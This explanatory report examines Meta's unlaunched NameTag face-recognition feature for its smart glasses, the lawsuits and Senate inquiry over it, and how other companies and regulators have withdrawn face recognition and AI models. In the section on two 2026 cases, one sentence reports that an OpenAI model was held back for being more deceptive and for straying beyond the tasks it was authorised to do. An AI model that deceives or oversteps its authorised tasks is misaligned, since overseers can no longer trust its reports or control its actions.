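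Before publishing, WIRED asked Meta ten questions, including whether the company had already created the face profiles, how long the app would keep data about people it did not recognise, and whether that data would ever go to Meta's servers. Meta declined to answer them. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, said the company could not explain how the system would work because "the feature does not exist". Bosworth, by then chief technology officer, called the reporting "incredibly misleading" and "absolutely dishonest".

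On 5 June, the day after the story, Meta released a version of the app without the recognition software or the folder for unrecognised faces. Only fragments remained, such as a label in a debugging menu and a dead link meant to open a recognised person's profile. Meta did not tell WIRED why it had removed the code or whether it had planned to do so before the story. The following Monday, Stone described the feature as "purely exploratory" and said Meta had made no final decision about it.

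Stone's two statements are hard to reconcile, since one said the feature did not exist and the other said Meta was exploring it. In the first, he may have meant only that customers could not use NameTag, which was true. Meta may also not have decided whether to launch it, since companies often ship unfinished code and switch it on much later or never. But Meta had built enough of the system for an outsider to make it recognise a face, and critics had good reason to ask how it worked.

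Removing the NameTag code committed Meta to very little, because the feature had no public users and Meta could put the code back in an ordinary app update. By contrast, when Meta deleted the Facebook templates in 2021, it also gave up permissions that it would have to ask for again. EFF noted that Meta would not say whether it planned to bring NameTag back or what it had done with any data collected in internal testing.

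### The new lawsuit and the Senate inquiry

In September 2026 plaintiffs filed a new class action against Meta in Illinois. Meta denied the claims.

NameTag would have matched faces on the user's phone, whereas Facebook kept its photo-tagging templates on its own servers. This raises a BIPA question that the photo-tagging case did not, which is whether Meta would have collected or possessed the face data at all. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court held that Apple did not collect or possess the fingerprint and face data that its customers used to unlock their devices, because the data stayed on those devices. Meta could make a similar argument. But Apple's customers scanned themselves, while NameTag would have scanned everyone in front of the wearer, including people who had never used a Meta product. EFF argued in February that Meta could not possibly get consent from all of them. Meta's ability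 to update the database would also weaken the comparison with Apple. If the feature never ran outside testing, however, a court might find that Meta had collected very little.

On 29 October two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Edward Markey of Massachusetts, opened an inquiry into allegations that the glasses capture sensitive images of users and bystanders without consent and that Meta uses the data to train AI models (Law360, *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*). The inquiry is broader than face recognition, since a camera can invade people's privacy without identifying them. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the senators called the glasses "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders" and gave Meta until 25 November to respond (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*). By early December no reply from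 Meta appears to have become public, and there was no sign of a NameTag launch or a ruling in the Illinois case.

### NameTag and the promises of 2021

Meta's firmest commitment in 2021 was to shut down Facebook's recognition system and delete its templates. NameTag did not break that commitment, because it belonged to a different product and nothing published about it shows that Meta had kept the old templates. Meta would not say whether the database of face profiles existed, so it is unknown whether the company planned to make new templates from Facebook photos.

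Pesenti had also described a company-wide move away from "broad identification" and towards checking that people are who they say they are. NameTag went in the opposite direction, since its purpose was to tell wearers who somebody else was. Meta could fairly answer that NameTag did not break its specific commitments, because its spokesman had excluded the metaverse products within a week of the announcement. But anyone who had read only Pesenti's post had good reason not to expect a product like NameTag.

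Meta can better defend its use of on-device recognition, which Pesenti had praised and said the company would explore for future devices. NameTag stored its database and matched faces on the phone. It is unclear how private this would have been, because Meta could send updates to the database and would not say whether data about unrecognised people might be sent to the company.

Meta did worst on its pledge to "continue to be public about intended use". It was open about the scam advert and account recovery checks, which were easy to defend, but secretive about NameTag, the use that most needed explaining. The public learned of NameTag from leaked documents, and then learned from journalists that it was already in the app. Meta had distributed the software, including the wording of its alerts, to millions of phones, and then refused to explain it. This makes the secrecy harder to excuse than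 it would be for a laboratory prototype, even though few companies announce every feature they experiment with and a use that nobody has approved is arguably not yet an intended one.

Pesenti had also promised openness about people's control over these systems and their data. A wearer could presumably have chosen whether to use NameTag, but a passerby would have had no setting to change and might never have known about the scan. Meta might have built some protection for bystanders before a launch, but it had described none by the time WIRED found the code.

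Meta has not published any review of NameTag under the responsible innovation framework. The senators have asked whether the company carried out detailed human rights due diligence and safety testing on the glasses, according to Slashdot's *Two US Senators Raise Privacy Concerns About Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (2026).

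## Other withdrawals of deployed AI, and how this one compares

Many organisations have stopped using an AI system after people objected to it. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) call this "algorithm abandonment", which they define as an organisation's decision to stop designing, developing or using an algorithmic system because of its actual or possible harms. Their definition also covers systems that were never deployed and cases where a court or government forces the organisation to stop.

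### Forty campaigns against algorithms

Johnson and colleagues began with cases they knew from earlier research. They went through three databases of AI incidents, consulted activists and academics, and searched for more cases outside the United States and Europe. They chose 40 cases that covered different fields and had enough public records to reconstruct a timeline. They stopped adding cases when new ones no longer revealed new themes.

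By the time of the study, 24 of the 40 systems (60%) had been dropped somewhere. This share is a poor guide to how often such campaigns succeed, because well-documented cases are likely to be the ones that drew press attention. The researchers also counted a product with many customers as abandoned if even one customer gave it up.

In most of the 24 cases the owner chose to stop. Withdrawals imposed by courts or regulators took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm had set home care budgets for disabled people, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice before they got a settlement. By contrast, the US National Eating Disorders Association took two days to announce that it would shut down its chatbot, Tessa, after an activist's screenshots of the chatbot's dieting advice went viral.

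Facebook's photo tagging is not among the 40, but much of its history fits the six phases that Johnson and colleagues identified:

- Discovery: the public learns that a system exists or does harm. Anyone could see Tag Suggestions on the screen, so the early complaints were about consent and the stored templates.
- Diagnosis: critics gather evidence about how the system works. European regulators and the Illinois plaintiffs did most of this, since outsiders could not inspect the templates.
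- Dissemination: critics take their case to a wider audience, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Consumer Reports did.
- Dialogue: the owner answers its critics. Facebook did much of this in court.
- Decision: the owner repairs the system, abandons it or leaves it alone. Facebook tried repair first, by making the feature opt-in, and many owners in the study did the same before giving up.
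- Death: the owner winds the system down, and people may seek redress for past harm.

The phases can repeat. Facebook had already withdrawn the feature in the EU in 2012 and brought it back there in 2018.

The study also lists seven factors that help or hinder abandonment. Consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them, and stand-alone products were easier to drop than those that other processes depended on. The other factors were what the owner wanted the system for, whether the public knew about it, whether outsiders could audit it, how visible the criticism was and how receptive regulators were.

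Photo tagging was easy to remove because little else depended on it apart from the photo descriptions for blind users. But Facebook took almost eleven years from launch to remove it, which is very slow for a consumer product. One reason may be that the person who saw a suggested name was often not the person whose face had been scanned. Johnson and colleagues found that campaigns against a system take longer when its users apply it to other people.

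The study's division between endings by choice and endings by law also fits the shutdown poorly, because counting it simply as Meta's choice would understate the role of the Illinois case. Johnson and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. They worked from public sources and suspect that owners often had unannounced reasons, such as pressure from shareholders or financial forecasts.

"Death" fits worst, because Meta deleted the templates but kept the recognition model. The study also uses "reincarnation" for abandoned technology that reappears elsewhere. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which predicted where crime would happen, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. SoundThinking, another police technology company, bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and still maintains versions of the software. One of the study's 40 cases is Galactica,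 Meta's language model for science. Meta took down the public demo within three days of releasing it and relabelled the model as available to researchers only. NameTag would be a partial reincarnation of photo tagging, since Meta built both for similar purposes, but it would have needed new templates.

Rite Aid is the only company in the study's face recognition cases that stopped using the technology voluntarily and was later barred from resuming. The American drugstore chain had used it to watch customers in more than 200 shops. It stopped after a Reuters investigation in 2020, and in 2023 the FTC banned it from using face recognition for five years, a restriction Meta has never faced.

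### IBM, Amazon and Microsoft

Three large technology companies had retreated from face recognition before Meta did. They announced their decisions within four days of one another in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. According to Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the ACLU and dozens of other groups had already asked Amazon in May 2018 to stop selling the technology to governments, and they extended the demand to Microsoft and Google a year later. Johnson and colleagues write that many organisations cited the Gender Shades audit when they adopted moratoriums. The audit had found that commercial face analysis worked less well for some races and for women.

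IBM withdrew first and promised the most. Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020) reported that its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress on 8 June 2020 that the company no longer offered "general purpose" face recognition or analysis software. Digital Trends' *IBM will no longer develop or research facial recognition tech* reported that IBM would also stop developing the technology. The promise covered all customers and had no end date, but the words "general purpose" left room for exceptions. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a $69.8 million contract with the British government for a biometrics platform that would give police and immigration officials a face matching function. IBM said the contract was consistent with its 2020 commitment. As of 2026, it does not appear to have resumed selling a general-purpose product.

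Amazon's promise was much narrower. On 10 June 2020 it stopped police from using Rekognition, its image analysis service, for one year, hoping to give Congress time to pass rules. In May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium "until further notice" without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021).

The moratorium was still in the service terms that AWS updated in May 2026. It covers only police departments' use of the face comparison feature in criminal investigations. Police may still use the feature to look for missing persons. The same terms require "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations to have a trained person make any decision that affects someone's civil liberties, and to tell the public how they use the technology. This suggests that the moratorium does not bar every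 law enforcement agency. According to Computer Weekly, Amazon has said that nothing in a US Department of Justice disclosure showed the FBI violating the moratorium.

Whether Amazon has kept even this narrow promise is disputed. According to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition, docs differ*, a former employee, Charles Forrest, alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon had sold Rekognition to police in the UK, which Amazon denied. The moratorium does not cover armies. In November 2026 The Guardian reported, from leaked documents and military sources, that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers to use Rekognition. An AWS spokesperson replied that the company had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to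 Amazon servers, report claims*.

Microsoft promised on 11 June 2020 not to sell face recognition to US police departments until a national law "grounded in human rights" governed it. Two years later it restricted other customers too. In *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* (2022), Microsoft's Sarah Bird announced that new customers would have to apply for access and explain their intended use, and that existing customers had a year to do the same. Microsoft also withdrew tools that inferred a person's emotional state, gender or age from a face. It kept them for Seeing AI, its app that describes the world to blind people, whereas Meta's shutdown also ended the Facebook feature that named friends in photos for blind users.

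Microsoft's police pledge lasts until Congress meets a condition. Congress has not met it, so the pledge still holds by its own terms. In September 2026, lawmakers were still reintroducing a bill that would require Congress to explicitly authorise federal biometric systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

Amazon, IBM and Microsoft each gave up little business with the police. Most departments bought from lesser-known firms, as Fox 13 Seattle's *Amazon to extend pause on police use of facial recognition* pointed out, so they could keep using face recognition. Meta's shutdown went further because it ended identification on Facebook for every user and involved deleting data. Amazon had no comparable database of its own to delete, because its customers supply the photos and control the face data that Rekognition computes from them.

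### Everalbum had to delete its models

The closest case in which a company lost its recognition model as well as its face data involved Everalbum, a small Californian company with a photo storage app called Ever. Like Facebook, it had a feature, on by default, that grouped photos by the faces in them. It also used millions of faces from its users' photos to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses. The FTC accused it of misleading users about their control over the feature, and of keeping photos it had promised to delete when users deactivated their accounts.

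The FTC's order, *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc.* (2021), required the company to delete those photos, the face data of users who had not expressly consented, and any face recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called this an "important course correction" because the agency had previously let companies keep technology built from improperly obtained data.

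The FTC's 2019 order against Facebook did not require the company to delete DeepFace, although that model was also trained on users' photos. The FTC could have ordered this, as it did with Everalbum's models, if it had shown that Facebook obtained the photos deceptively.

Everalbum stayed in face recognition after losing the models, though. The company, by then called Paravision, said it had already released a new model that used no data from Ever's users. Model deletion takes away what a company gained from the data and makes it pay to train a replacement, but a company with another source of faces can start again.

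### Two cases from 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Customers lost a working product, as Facebook's users had, but the government made the decision and the withdrawal lasted 19 days. The case shows that a developer can withdraw a leading model quickly when it has to, but not whether one would do so by choice.

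OpenAI's case is the reverse. The company shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI held the model back by choice, presumably at some commercial cost, but nobody outside the company had come to rely on it. Johnson and colleagues' definition could cover this decision, but it is a weaker parallel to Facebook's withdrawal. It was also short-lived, as OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

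### The literature on technological restraint

Researchers who study whether people can hold back a dangerous technology have collected many historical examples, but two of the best-known studies relevant to AI do not discuss Facebook's shutdown.

*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, surveys such examples. Most of them involve states and weapons. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered, as well as radiological weapons and nuclear-powered aircraft. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember only the weapons that states built. The essay appeared nine months after Meta's announcement but doesn't mention Facebook or face recognition. Maas has also described a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed analysis.

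Maas doubts that the record of past restraint carries over easily to AI. Actors found it easier to hold back alone when a technology needed long development with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Maas thinks these conditions are absent or weaker for AI. Facebook's photo tagging met two of them: one company controlled the system, and many people disliked face recognition. That makes it an easier case for restraint than advanced AI, which several competing companies are developing and already selling.

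The research group AI Impacts collects cases of what it calls resisted technological temptations. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases in which someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it, because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect them. According to Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, the group had completed studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Its wider list of candidates, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, ranges from genetically modified crops to airships and does not include face recognition.

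The Facebook shutdown would probably fail both parts of this test. Photo tagging seems to have been worth little to Meta, while AI Impacts estimates that the nuclear power some countries gave up was worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Further lawsuits, one of the harms most likely to have motivated Meta, would have fallen on Meta itself. If the "growing societal concerns" that Pesenti cited were the real reason, the case would pass the second part but still not the first.

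### The cases side by side

| Case | Who decided | Data or models deleted | Model kept? | Did the capability come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2021 | Meta, after lawsuits | More than a billion templates, by Meta's account | Yes | Partly: scam and account checks from 2024; NameTag built but not launched |
| IBM, 2020 | IBM | None announced | IBM has not said | Partly: a British government contract in 2023 |
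| Amazon, 2020 | Amazon | None announced | Yes | It never left, except for police investigations |
| Microsoft, 2020 and 2022 | Microsoft | None announced | Yes, for recognition | It never left for approved customers; the police pledge has no end date |
| Everalbum, 2021 | The FTC, in a settlement | Photos, face data and models | No | Yes, with a new model |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | The US government | None | Yes | Yes, after 19 days |
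| OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI, before release | None announced | OpenAI has not said | A later model came out in November |
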